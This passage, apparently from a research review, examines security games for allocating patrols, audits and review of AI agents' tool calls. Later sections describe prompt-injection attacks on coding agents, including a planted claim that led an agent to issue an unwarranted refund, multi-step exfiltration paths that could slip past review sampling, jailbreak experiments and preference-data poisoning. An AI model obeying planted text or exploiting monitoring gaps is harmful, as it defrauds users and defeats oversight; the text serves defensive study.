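| Minutes of patrol | 855 | 765 |
| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures per 30 minutes | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| Schedule changes because of delays | 18 | 16 |
| Schedule changes by choice | 0 | 8 |

The game's schedules produced about 60% more captures (warnings, citations or arrests) than the random schedules, a statistically significant difference. The officers also seem to have preferred the game's schedules, without knowing what they were. They left the random schedule for a better spot on eight of the ten days but never left the game's schedule. Their local knowledge should have made the random schedule more effective, so the comparison if anything understates the game's advantage.

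This is the best field evidence for security games, but it supports a fairly narrow claim. Officers on the game's schedules caught more people because they checked more people. Under either schedule, officers caught about 16% of the passengers they checked. The game's schedules used ridership data to send officers to busier trains and stations, while the random scheduler ignored ridership.

A simpler rule using the same data might have done as well. In the four-tool example, dividing reviews in proportion to value achieves about three-quarters of the equilibrium's improvement over uniform coverage, without any game theory. The Metro trial did not test such a rule, or try stationing officers at the most crowded places. Delle Fave and colleagues concede that stationing officers there might have caught as many people or more in the short run, but argue that riders would eventually learn to avoid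 those places. That is plausible, and such adaptation is the main reason to use a game, but three weeks of patrols gave riders too little time to learn anyone's schedule.

The trial was also small, with 27 hours of patrol. The significance tests treat each half-hour as an independent sample because officers checked different passengers in each. But half-hours from the same patrol had the same officers, day and part of the timetable, so they probably provide less information than the same number of independent samples would. A difference as large as 60% may well be real despite this, but its exact size is less reliable.

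*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger exercise on the Metro that tested counterterrorism patrols. For one day, 80 officers in 23 teams protected ten stations. They followed schedules written by people for the first three hours and later followed schedules from the game for another three. Every half hour, observers at each station rated their agreement with 12 statements about security there. The game's schedules scored higher on 11 of them. The exception was about whether the schedule had kept officers from completing an action, which observers who hadn't seen the schedules found hard to judge.

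The exercise shows that the software can coordinate a large force and that its patrols looked better to observers. There were no attackers, so it couldn't show more than that. The officers always used the game's schedules second, after three hours of practice and a debriefing. The same researchers also tested patrols against ordinary crime for two hours on each of two days. The officers wrote five citations and made two arrests, but there were no other figures to compare these with.

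### Snares in Uganda and Cambodia

Wildlife rangers face attackers who strike often and leave evidence behind. At one point Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres, and they still removed over a thousand snares a year. The program PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) divides a park into one-kilometre squares and uses past patrol records to predict where poachers will set snares. It then plans patrol routes by treating the contest between rangers and poachers as a game. Each route must start and end at a patrol post.

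The field tests mostly concern the predictions. Perrault and colleagues report that rangers went to two seldom-patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, that the model had predicted were hotspots. In a month they found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of the months on record. Tambe adds in his lecture that they also found a poached elephant. In a longer test, rangers went to 27 areas over eight months, some with high predicted risk and some with low. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones.

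The eight-month test counted snares per kilometre, so its result can't be explained by rangers walking further where they expected to find snares, though it could still reflect their searching harder there. The result is good evidence that the model correctly predicted where the snares were. The test didn't address whether the game's routes were better than those experienced rangers would choose for themselves.

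Rangers at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia found 521 snares a month with PAWS in 2019, up from 101 a month in 2018, according to Tambe's lecture. The lecture gives no figures for how far they walked in either year, or for how many snares poachers set. Finding more snares is good news if the number in the forest stayed the same, but the increase could also mean that poaching rose.

### Why deterrence is so hard to measure

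The Srepok figures show a general problem with counting what patrols catch. The count rises when a patrol gets better at finding offenders and falls when it deters them, so a patrol that deterred everyone and a patrol that detected no one would both record zero arrests. The gun seizures at Los Angeles airport therefore can't serve as evidence that ARMOR deterred anyone. If they bear on deterrence at all, they show that some people were not deterred.

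Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring deterrence directly requires knowing how many attacks would have happened without the security measure. For terrorism at a single airport, that number is probably zero in most years, with or without ARMOR. Jain and colleagues considered alternating between old and new schedules for six months to a year but decided against it, because passenger numbers, politics and the attackers themselves would all have to stay the same throughout. Attackers also respond to what they have observed, so someone who had watched a mixture of the two schedules would behave differently from someone who had watched only one. Taylor and colleagues add that switching off a defence to see what happens is likely to be unethical.

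They suggest some indirect tests. If arrests at checkpoints rose while other arrests stayed level, the checkpoints had probably improved, but the police treat those numbers as sensitive. Experts could also plan or stage attacks on the airport, though staging one would put them at risk because armed officers might think it was real. None of these tests would measure deterrence directly, and the use of mock attackers in Boston is the closest anyone came to doing so.

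Whether a deployment deterred attackers also depends on what deterrence means. Taylor and colleagues would count it as a success if ARMOR drove an attacker to another target, because the airport police are responsible only for the airport. A national agency, which is responsible for other targets too, could hardly agree. The question doesn't arise in the basic security game, because its attacker always attacks something. Even if the attacker could choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero, the one in the four-tool example would still attack.

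Deterrence would be easier to study where offences are common. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues propose a year-long trial on the Metro to see how riders respond once they have had time to notice the patrols. Security agencies tend to resist long experiments because the experiments interfere with daily work, and the researchers were given only a few weeks.

Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with fraud detection, where attacks are frequent, analysts can often establish afterwards which alerts were right, and a company can try several strategies at once on live data. Monitoring AI agents is in some ways closer to fraud detection. A company that runs agents could apply different review rules to different groups of them, plant harmless injections and count how many the reviewers catch. That would give it better evidence about catching attacks than the airport police had. It would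 still struggle to know how many real attackers looked at its defences and went elsewhere.

### Who did the evaluating, and the $100 million

Tambe's group wrote or co-wrote almost all of the evaluations above, usually with the agency that was using the software. The Metro study has a co-author from the sheriff's department, and the Boston paper has several from the Coast Guard. Such collaboration is hard to avoid when the data are secret, and the researchers are often frank about the limits of their evidence. But agencies that have adopted a system have reasons to speak well of it. When AAAI, an association of AI researchers, gave Tambe a prize, its citation for the security work relied on testimony to Congress by the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard (AAAI, 2023).

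Some accounts estimate the benefits in dollars. The Mittal South Asia Institute (2022) at Harvard wrote that the research is credited with saving US agencies more than $100 million. The published calculations account for about $64 million of this. They come from CREATE, a USC research centre that studies the risks and economics of terrorism. CREATE had also helped to fund ARMOR, so it was estimating the return on its own investment.

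The estimate for ARMOR in Maya (2019), *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, assumes that the airport needed two teams with the software and would have needed four without it. At the airport's pay rates, with a quarter of the work done as overtime, using two fewer teams saves about $3.03 million a year. Extra seizures of drugs and guns add $145,000 a year. Over ten years this comes to $31.8 million, from which Maya subtracts costs of about $1.1 million. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Maya finds a median net benefit of $29.0 million.

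About 95% of the benefit thus depends on the assumption that ARMOR halved the number of teams needed. Maya gives no source for this assumption, which resembles the result that three dog teams beat six. That result comes from the model and from a comparison with uniform schedules, which the airport hadn't been using. The police don't appear to have cut their patrols by half, since they ran more checkpoints after ARMOR than before. The $29 million is best understood as an estimate of what the same security would have cost with more staff, if the model is right about how many more would have been needed.

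Maya gives a median benefit of $35.5 million for PROTECT but doesn't show the calculation. The benefit is classed as lower vulnerability at the same cost, so the figure would be the value of making attacks less likely to succeed rather than money the Coast Guard saved. It covers six past years of use and four future ones. Tambe's lecture dates PROTECT to 2011–2017, so the system may not have been used in most of those future years.

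Tambe lists savings of $30 million for ARMOR, $35 million for PROTECT and an unspecified larger benefit for IRIS. If IRIS saved more than PROTECT, the total would pass $100 million, which may be where the figure comes from. There is no published calculation for IRIS, and even the published ones are rough. In *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research*, von Winterfeldt, Farrow and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to ten research products and got a total ranging from $54 million to $877 million. They describe many inputs as highly uncertain.

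### Which systems are still in use

Most of the original deployments have probably ended. Perrault and colleagues write that the airport police kept ARMOR for about ten years, and Maya's figures cover 2008 to 2017, with a paid commercial upgrade from 2014. PROTECT spread from Boston to other ports, and USC Viterbi Magazine at one point counted four, including Los Angeles and Long Beach. A version for escorting ferries ran in New York, Boston and Houston. If Tambe's dates are right, all these deployments had stopped by the end of 2017.

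IRIS was still scheduling air marshals in 2020, according to its developers, and there seems to be no later public information about its use. The sheriff's department was still evaluating the Metro program in 2014, according to Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues. Perrault and colleagues, writing in 2020, mention no use of the program after the 2013 trial.

The evidence of current use is strongest for PAWS. By 2020 its developers were building it into SMART, a program that more than 800 protected areas use to record patrols, and in 2022 Tambe linked PAWS to seven parks in Asia and Africa. A park can use SMART without PAWS, so probably far fewer than 800 plan their patrols with PAWS.

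## From patrols to audits: games for reviewing logs, alerts and AI systems

The police at Los Angeles airport had a fixed set of eight terminals to protect, but people who review logs and alerts have a constantly changing number of records to inspect. Yan, Li and colleagues report in *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patient records about 1.8 million times each workday. Automatic rules flag more than 30,000 of those accesses as suspicious. Nearly all of the flagged accesses are innocent, and there are far more of them than the hospital's privacy officers can investigate.

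Coverage now depends on how busy the day is. If reviewers open 20 of the 200 alerts of some type, an attack that raises one such alert has about a 1/10 chance of being reviewed. On a day with 400 alerts, the same 20 checks reduce that chance to about 1/20. An attacker can therefore gain by choosing an action that looks like something employees do constantly. Similarly, a harmful email is less likely to be reviewed if it comes from an agent that sends hundreds of emails a day.

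Audits can also differ from patrols in the order of events. A patrol planner fixes the day's schedule in advance, but an auditor can see how many alerts of each type have come in before deciding which to open. A complete strategy therefore has to cover every combination of alert counts that might occur. The attacker is also often an employee, whom the organisation can identify and punish. Researchers have added these features to the security game a few at a time.

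### Choosing the punishment as well as the inspections

In the four-tool example, an attacker loses 2 when a reviewer catches the attack, and the company cannot change that number. An employer can choose the penalty for its own staff, because it can warn, suspend or fire them. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds this choice of penalty to the security game. Its main example is a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without a good reason.

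The hospital chooses the probability p of auditing each target, and a single punishment x between 0 and 1. An employee who commits a violation can expect

p(A − x) + (1 − p)U.

U is what the violation is worth if the hospital doesn't audit it, and A is what it is worth, before any punishment, if the hospital does. The hospital's expected payoff has the same form as in a security game, with one more term, −ax. The hospital bears this loss whatever happens, because harsh rules create a fearful workplace and lower productivity. Without this term, the hospital would have little reason not to choose the harshest punishment.

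Punishment can substitute for inspections. Suppose the company in the four-tool example could raise the attacker's loss from 2 to 6 without adding reviewers. The equilibrium coverages would become about 49% for payments, 32% for email and 19% for the command line, and the attacker's best payoff would fall from 3.33 to 2.14. With the loss still at 2, staff would have to review 36% of all calls instead of 25% to reduce the payoff by the same amount. Whether the harsher penalty is worthwhile depends on a, the cost of severity.

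The extra choice makes the game harder to solve. The employee's expected punishment is p times x, and the hospital chooses both, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Fixing x makes it one again, but the hospital's payoff can rise, fall and rise again as x increases. A search that starts at a middling value of x and moves towards whichever side looks better may therefore stop at a peak that is not the highest.

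Blocki and colleagues get around this with a property that the four-tool solution also has. In the best solution, every target either gets no audits or is exactly as attractive to the employee as the one the employee attacks, except in two simple cases that they solve separately. Their algorithm uses this property to sort the targets and reduce the problem to one unknown. It can get as close to the best solution as the user wants in a reasonable time.

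Real organisations have several auditors, and not all of them can check everything. A manager may audit only direct reports, and a specialist in financial fraud may be unable to audit for privacy violations. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to such cases and also lets the punishment differ between targets. Its experiments measure computing speed, and neither paper tests its policies on records from a real audit.

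Both papers also assume a single attacker, while a hospital has thousands of employees who might break the rules on the same day. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies an auditor who commits to a policy when facing many different agents at once. It contrasts this setting with security games, in which the cost of inspection does not grow with the number of attackers.

Audit games fit misuse of an LLM agent by a company's own staff better than they fit prompt injection. The company can discipline an employee who tells the agent to copy a customer list, but it usually doesn't know who hid an instruction in a web page.

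### Attacks that hide among false alarms

When hackers broke into the retailer Target in 2013, its detection systems raised alarms that went unnoticed among many other alerts. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, cite this case as a reason to treat analysts' time as the scarce resource. They developed their scenario with experts from the US Air Force, whose networks produce millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most of them, but analysts still have to review thousands.

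The attacker in their game chooses a computer system and a method of attack. The method determines how likely each kind of alert is. In one of their examples, an attack that floods a system with traffic raises a high-severity alert 80% of the time, a medium one 15% and a low one 5%. The defender decides how many alerts of each severity, from each system, to give each analyst. Analysts differ in how fast they work and in how well they recognise each method.

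The model therefore uses effective coverage. Suppose a system produces 200 medium-severity alerts in a shift, analysts open 40 of them, and they recognise 80% of the attacks they look at. An attack that raises one of those alerts has an effective coverage of 40/200 × 0.8, or 16%.

Analysts can't handle fractions of alerts, so the fast methods that work for simple patrols can produce plans that are impossible to carry out. If each alert takes 0.4 of a shift, an analyst can finish only two per shift, but the plan may require an average of 2.5, which no mixture of real assignments can achieve. Schlenker and colleagues prove that finding the best workable plan is computationally hard in general, and they offer a shortcut that took under a minute for 14 analysts and 100 systems.

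With ten analysts and four types of alert, the defender's average payoff was −7.52 under the game-based method, −9.09 under a greedy rule that reviews the most severe alerts from the most critical systems, and −9.65 under random assignment. The greedy rule overprotected some systems and left others nearly unprotected, much as reviewing only payments left email unprotected in the four-tool example.

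These figures come from 30 games with randomly generated payoffs. As in the airport simulations, the attacker behaved exactly as the model assumes. Schlenker and colleagues do not report that the Air Force used the method.

### Snooping in a hospital's patient records

Yan and colleagues came closer to practice by using logs from the Vanderbilt hospital. Their attacker is an employee who might open the record of a relative, colleague or neighbour out of curiosity. The employee knows the audit policy and chooses either to open one patient's record or to leave the records alone.

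The auditor has time for a fixed number of checks a day. The full set of possible strategies is far too large to search, so the auditor's policy combines a cap on the checks each type of alert can use with a randomly drawn order of types. The auditor works through the types in that order, up to each cap, until the day's time runs out. Types late in the order may get no checks, and because the order is random, employees can't predict which types those will be.

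If q is the probability that the auditor catches the employee and R is the value of an undetected look at the record, the employee can expect

(1 − q)R − 15q − 1.

The 15 is the penalty, and the 1 is what an employee loses by trying. The auditor loses what the employees gain, so the auditor aims to minimize the sum of the employees' best payoffs. Even when the order is fixed, no known method finds the best caps quickly in every case, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate search. They could compute the exact answer for an artificial example with five employees and eight files, and the search came within 1% of it at its finer settings.

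The hospital data covered 28 workdays in 2017 and 48.6 million accesses, nearly 80% of which were repeats, where an employee opened the same patient's record again on the same day. After removing the repeats, Yan and colleagues defined seven types of alert from what the employee and patient had in common. They then sampled 50 employees and 50 patients, which gave 2,500 possible accesses, and assumed that every sampled employee was willing to snoop.

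| What employee and patient share | Average number of alerts | Value of an undetected look | Share to check for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 183 | 10 | 36% |
| Department | 32 | 12 | 41% |
| Neighbourhood | 114 | 12 | 41% |
| Surname and address | 15 | 24 | 59% |
| Surname and neighbourhood | 24 | 25 | 60% |
| Address and neighbourhood | 20 | 25 | 60% |
| Surname, address and neighbourhood | 32 | 27 | 62% |

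The last column follows from the formula. Viewing the record of someone with the same surname is worth 10, so it no longer brings a net gain once the auditor catches 9/25 of such cases.

Three simpler policies served as baselines for the game's policy. One used the game's caps but put the alert types in random order. Another used random caps with the best order for those caps. The third went through the types in order of how much a violation would be worth, checking as many alerts of each type as possible before moving to the next.

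The game's policy did best overall across budgets of 10 to 100 checks, and random caps came next in most cases. Checking alert types in order of value did very badly, even though it seems the most sensible, because employees could work out which types the auditor would never reach. With 90 or more checks, less than a quarter of the roughly 420 alerts, the game's policy cut the auditor's loss to zero, meaning that no employee in the model found snooping worthwhile. In a similar test on 1,000 credit applications from a public German dataset, the loss also reached zero with a large enough budget.

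The deterrence result is probably less general than it sounds. With average numbers of alerts, the shares in the table add up to about 180 checks, and day-to-day variation is hardly enough to bring that down to 90. The 50 sampled employees probably couldn't trigger every type of alert, which would explain the difference. The caps at a budget of 20 also suggest this, because the policy allowed up to 11 checks for address and neighbourhood but none for surname and neighbourhood, although a violation is worth 25 in both cases. A hospital with thousands of employees would presumably have someone who could trigger each type.

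The payoffs are also invented. Yan and colleagues call them ad hoc and say this doesn't affect the comparison between policies, but they later concede that they don't know how much other values would change it. They also list other simplifications, including a zero-sum game and fully rational attackers. Every attack is instantaneous too, so the model leaves out the auditor's chance to interrupt an attack that takes several days.

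Vanderbilt's privacy officers use these logs for their audits. But the study replays past records and doesn't report that the officers followed the game's policy.

### Attackers who respond to the backlog

An attacker who can see which alerts have piled up may wait for a good moment to attack. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game played over many half-hour periods. In each period, the attacker sees how many alerts of each type are waiting and which ones the defender has opened before, then chooses a set of attacks. The defender sees only the alerts and chooses which to open.

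There are too many possible situations to list, so both sides use neural networks that learn by trial and error. The procedure starts with a few simple policies for each side and finds the equilibrium among them. It then trains the best new attacker it can against the current defence, and the best new defender it can against the current attacks. Both join the collection, and the cycle repeats until neither side gains much from a new policy. This took fewer than 15 rounds. The defender ends up with a random mixture of policies.

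The first test ran Suricata, a widely available program that raises alerts about network traffic, on recorded traffic that included staged attacks. The network had only ten desktop computers, so Tong and colleagues multiplied the false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network.

In their data, attacks differ greatly in how many alerts they raise. A brute-force attempt to guess passwords raised 1,230 alerts of a type that also had about 7,200 false ones in each period. An attack using Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in encryption software, raised 4 alerts of a type with about 1,600 false ones, and 10 of another type with about 17,400. The model assumes that opening any one of an attack's alerts exposes the attack. Checking 100 random alerts of the right type would then almost certainly catch the password guessing, but checking 100 of the type with about 1,600 false alerts would have only a 23%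 chance of catching Heartbleed. A prompt injection that causes one fraudulent payment may leave only one suspicious record, so it is more like Heartbleed.

The learned policy did about 50% better than spreading checks evenly across alert types. Suricata's built-in priorities did worse than even spreading, because the attacker can predict from a fixed ranking which alerts nobody will open. If the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could mount, the learned policy lost only about 5% of its performance.

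The second test used 284,807 credit card transactions, and the learned policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Two of the alternatives were earlier game-based methods, one of which, like the method of Yan and colleagues, sets both the order of types and the number of checks for each. In some cases the earlier methods did worse than spreading checks evenly, which uses no game at all, because they plan for each period separately while the attacker adapts from one period to the next.

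Preparing for a clever attacker can also make a defender do worse against a simple one. When the attacker always went for the most damaging fraud, one of the earlier methods beat the learned policy by 8% to 13%. But the same method did nearly 18% worse than expected when the attacker chose more carefully and the defender had a large budget. Software played the attacker in both tests and no analysts took part, so the results don't show how well people would carry out the policy.

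### Three proposals for overseeing AI

Kim and colleagues, including Tambe, a founder of the field, propose using security games at three points in a language model's lifecycle. They cite the patrol deployments as evidence that the method can work at scale. Their paper contains no experiments, but it lists problems that someone would have to solve first for each proposal.

One proposal is to audit training data. Companies pay large numbers of people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to prefer the answers those people chose. A malicious worker can corrupt the comparisons, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of them noticeably changed a model's behaviour. Under the proposal, the company would commit to auditing the comparisons at random, with more checks on those that most influence the model.

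To set the payoffs, the company would need to know how much harm a given corrupted comparison does to the finished model. This harm is hard to estimate when the data are noisy and keep changing, and when several workers may be colluding. Attackers would see only part of the audit policy, but the standard game assumes they see all of it. Kim and colleagues defend this assumption as a cautious starting point, but they want to know what the method could guarantee against weaker attackers.

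Another proposal uses a security game to plan the testing of a model before its release. A company has a limited number of reviewers, both human experts and weaker models, to look for dangerous behaviour in areas such as coding, medicine and law. Medical errors can do more harm than coding errors, even if coding errors are more common. Solving the game would give the share of each reviewer's time to spend on each area, and the reviewers would then choose their own tests. The "attacker" in the game may be a person looking for a weak spot, or may only represent uncertainty about where the model will fail.

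Here the payoffs are harder to estimate because they should reflect rare disasters rather than average errors. Experts, weaker models and automatic tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework describes them all. There are few records of real attacks to show how attackers choose targets. The problem most relevant to LLM agents is that many tasks, including those that use tools, take several steps, and it is unclear how to define a weakness that spans several steps as a target.

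The remaining proposal would choose which model, or team of models, handles each task. A company might use a cheap model for routine questions and a more reliable one for sensitive data, while expecting attackers to target the tasks given to the weaker model. It would have to make these choices in real time while still learning each model's risks. The range of tasks is open-ended, and new kinds of failure could change the payoffs quickly.

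Kim and colleagues mention human approval of an agent's critical actions and limits on its access to sensitive tools. They suggest that a security game could be used to decide where such oversight should go, but they don't define the game or its targets.

### Experiments on software flaws and jailbreaks

*VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) applies a security game to the search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with a language model directing the work. The defender has limited computing time to find flaws before attackers do. The targets are the kernel's files and functions, and for each one the system chooses a method of analysis and how long to run it. After every round, it updates its estimate of where flaws are likely to be and solves the game again.

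The test replayed 847 known flaws from 2019 to 2025 on older versions of the kernel. Mishra scored each method by the number of confirmed flaws it found per unit of budget, with severe flaws counting for more.

| Method | Score | False alarms among findings sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for every file | 0.31 | 42.7% |
| Automated testing with random inputs | 0.42 | 31.4% |
| Automatic analysis of the code | 0.59 | 47.3% |
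| Several AI agents without a game | 0.81 | 24.6% |
| Full system | 1.13 | 15.1% |

AI agents without a game already score 0.81, so most of the full system's advantage over the simpler tools can't come from the game. To isolate the game's contribution, Mishra replaced the game with a standard rule for balancing promising options against untried ones. The score fell by about 21%, to 0.89. Removing the updates made after each round lowered the score more, by about 31%.

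However, the replay used known flaws, which do not move, and no attacker reacted to the search. The 21% therefore shows that the game's ranking was a good guide to where flaws had been, but it does not test the strategic part of the model. The language model may also have read about some of these flaws during training. Mishra describes a second test on current versions of Linux but gives no separate results for it.

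Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, study jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something it should refuse. They treat the conversation as a sequence of moves in which the model can answer, refuse or steer the user elsewhere, and the user sees the response before trying again. Steering can look safe but still give the user an opening for the next message, so the defender has to plan several moves ahead.

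There are too many possible conversations to work through, so their defence explores only some of them. It simulates what an attacker might try next, stores messages that succeeded or would have succeeded, and blocks new ones that are close to them in meaning. In tests with 200 attempts on the model DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two automated attackers succeeded 79.0 times on average without the defence and 39.4 times with it. With 100 attempts, the defence reduced that attacker's successes on all four models tested, from 46.4 to 17.7 on DeepSeek-V3 but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama-3.1-70B.

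Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence would rarely disturb ordinary users, but they didn't measure how often it refuses harmless requests. Their game also lacks the central feature of a security game, an inspection budget to divide among targets. The defence checks every message against the same rule, so it doesn't need to choose at random which ones to inspect.

Neither Mishra nor Han and Zhu test a security game that allocates monitoring across an agent's tools, and Kim and colleagues only suggest the idea. The research on alerts comes closer, because someone reviewing a queue of tool calls has much the same problem as an analyst reviewing a queue of alerts. A company could start as Tong and colleagues did, by replaying recorded activity that includes staged attacks and comparing the game's allocation with an even split and with a fixed ranking.

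## What counts as a target and what an attack on it is worth

A company that wants to use recorded activity to compare allocations first has to list the targets and put a value on each. There is no ready-made list of targets for an LLM agent like the list of terminals the airport police had. The four-tool example treated each tool as a target, but targets could also be kinds of call, such as payments to a new account, or whole paths from a stranger's text to a harmful effect.

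### Tools as targets

A list of tools is short, and the harness records which tool each call uses, but one tool can do very different things. Cline's agent could use its command line to list the files in a folder or to install a stranger's package. If the company gives the command line a single value, it has to use the value of the most harmful command, because that is the one an attacker will choose. Reviewers then have to check every command at the same high rate, and they spend most of their time on folder listings.

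Tools also depend on each other, although the game treats their payoffs as independent. Suppose the company's bank emails a code to approve each large payment. An attacker who controls the email tool then has part of what they need to make a payment, and the value of that part depends on how often the staff review payments. The company therefore can't give email a fixed value of 6 until it knows the coverage of payments, which is one of the things it was using the game to calculate.

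### Kinds of call as targets

Sorting calls by what they would do avoids some of this. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) marks an agent's action for a decision if it could change another system, send information out, change something that remains after the task, or deliver a result. The tool's name doesn't matter, so a command that deletes a file is marked but one that only reads it is not.

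This leaves far fewer calls to review. In their recordings of two coding agents, a task took about 25 tool calls on average, and only a little over two of those could have such an effect. Staff who can review a quarter of all calls could review all of these and the agent's final answer, if each took no longer to judge than an ordinary call.

Someone still has to work out a call's effect before it runs. This is hard with a command line, because an agent can write a script in one call and run it in the next with only the script's name as an argument. Liu and colleagues used a language model to pick out the relevant actions from finished recordings, and they concede it may have missed ambiguous ones. The attacker can also influence the arguments, as with the €500 threshold.

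A harder case is a call whose arguments are all correct. In one of their attacks, an agent had to check a shop's refunds against its orders. Without an attack, it issued two approved refunds and noted that the shop had already refunded another order. In the attacked run, the reply to the first refund ended with a planted claim that the money for that other order had bounced and never reached the customer. The agent checked the order number, amount and recipient against the shop's real records, and they matched. It then issued a third refund, of $3,612.59, and listed it in an otherwise normal report.

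A reviewer who saw only that call would see a refund to a real customer for the right amount. The problem was the reason for the refund, which the agent had read several steps earlier.

### Attacks that take several steps

The refund was one of 479 attacks that Liu and colleagues confirmed on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They first recorded each agent doing 320 ordinary tasks in settings such as order handling, email, code review and system administration. Language models then analyzed each recording and designed attacks for that task, choosing a harmful outcome, a text and a place to plant it, such as a file, a tool's description, a tool's reply or the agent's memory. The agent then repeated the task from the start. Nobody could adjust the attack while it ran, though a failure could inform the design of a new one.

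The researchers kept an attack only if it caused the planned harm through at least two connected steps while the agent carried on with its normal work. Of the 479 attacks they kept, 62 took two steps, 237 took three and 180 took four or more. In 387 of the 479, the agent still completed everything the user had asked for, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

The attacks show that current agents can carry a planted claim through several reasonable-looking steps to a harmful one, in every type of task in the study. These figures don't show how often such attacks succeed or how many steps real attackers use, because the researchers selected for success and considered the number of steps when choosing among candidates.

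For an attack like this, the natural target is the path from the planted text to the harm. But almost any task involves text that an attacker could have written. Liu and colleagues calculated that blocking every action that such text had influenced would stop 84% to 100% of the harmless actions. Their automatic checker also tests whether the user's request justified that influence and whether other evidence contradicts the text. Using Claude Sonnet 5 for these judgements, it blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and 6% to 8% of the others.

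There are also far too many paths to list. An assistant that makes 25 calls with four tools can use them in about a quadrillion different sequences, even ignoring the arguments passed in each call. The company may also not know that a path exists. Cline's maintainers would have left the shared cache off any list because they didn't realise the agent could reach it.

### Two steps, each reviewed 30% of the time

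Even for a single known path, the coverage of each step doesn't determine how well the path is protected. Suppose an attack has to read a secret file and then email it out, and staff review each of these calls with probability 0.3. The chance that they review at least one of the two calls depends on how the harness draws the reviews.

| How the harness draws the reviews | Attack meets at least one review | Attack meets both reviews |
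|---|---|---|
| Never both in the same task | 0.6 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Always both or neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With independent draws, the attack avoids both reviews with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it meets at least one with probability 0.51. If the reviews never coincide, the two chances add up to 0.6. If they always coincide, the probability stays at 0.3, because the second review never reaches an attack that the first one missed. In all three cases, the staff do the same amount of work and each tool's coverage is 0.3.

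If a reviewer can recognise the attack from either call alone, the company should avoid reviewing both. But reading a file and sending an email are each often innocent. If a reviewer must see both calls to recognise the attack, the ranking of the review schemes reverses. Reviewing both calls or neither catches 30% of attacks, reviewing each independently catches 9%, and never reviewing both catches none. The refund attack is closer to this case, since nobody could have judged the refund without knowing where the claim about the bounced payment came from.

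Patrol planners have a related but milder problem. Because air marshals fly round trips, the software can't set the coverage of the outbound and return flights separately. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) handles such limits by defining a game through the set of allocations the defender can carry out. But the attacker still strikes a single flight, so the defender can calculate the result from that flight's coverage alone. When an attack needs two calls, the result also depends on whether the same reviewer saw both.

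The closer comparison is an attacker who must travel through a city. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) studies police checkpoints on the roads of Mumbai. An earlier method, RANGER, chose a coverage for each road and estimated the chance of catching an attacker by adding up the coverages along the route. For the table above, that sum is 0.6, which is the true chance of catching the attacker only if the reviews never coincide.

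Their counterexample has three parallel roads leading to a target worth 1, and a single road leading on from there to a more valuable target. The police have two checkpoints. Whenever one is on the last road, the other must be on one of the first three, so some routes will have both. If the far target is worth 100, RANGER estimates the attacker's expected gain at only about 0.5, but by the researchers' formula it is at least 16.9. The police would do much better to always guard the last road and put the other checkpoint on one of the three parallel roads at random, which limits the attacker to 0.67. The error has no upper limit, because it grows with the value of the far target.

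Finding the exact best plan is difficult because even a network of 20 points, with a road between every pair, has about 6.6 billion billion routes. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues start with a small game and repeatedly enlarge it, much as Tong and colleagues later did for alerts. Jain's group tested the method on a map of southern Mumbai with 250 junctions and 600 streets, and concluded that it needed more work before police could use it there.

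A company may be able to avoid most of this difficulty by reviewing the last step of the attack. If every way of leaking the file ends in an email, the company can move all of its effort to email and review those calls with probability 0.6. It then reviews the attack with probability 0.6 however the harness makes its draws, and email is an ordinary target again. This requires more reviewing if the agent sends far more emails than it opens secret files, and it works only if the reviewer can see what led up to the email.

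The harness can also decide whether to review a step based on what has already happened in the task. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, opens one secret file in 50 of them, sends one email in 200, and does both in 10. Reviewing 30% of the file requests and 30% of the emails takes 75 reviews a day and gives at most a 0.6 chance of reviewing a step of the attack. Reviewing only the emails that follow a secret file takes 10 reviews a day and covers the attack every time. These numbers are invented, but the combination of two common steps will often be rare.

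An attacker could try to get around this rule by having the agent save the secret in its notes during one task and email the notes in another. Many of the attacks in *Blocking at the Boundary* passed through files or memory before causing harm, though within one task. The harness would therefore have to mark anything the agent writes after opening a secret file, and treat the marked notes as secret too. Kim and colleagues named multi-step attacks as an open problem for security games in AI, and a rule like this one covers only combinations that someone has thought of.

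### Where the patrol games got their payoffs

Once the company has its targets, it needs to know what an attack on each one is worth. ARMOR's developers got these values from sessions with experts on the airport. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the payoffs for each road depended on how likely a checkpoint there was to catch an attacker (less likely in heavy traffic), how much damage an attacker could do by that route, and how capable the attacker was. The game was not zero-sum, because even a captured terrorist might welcome the publicity.

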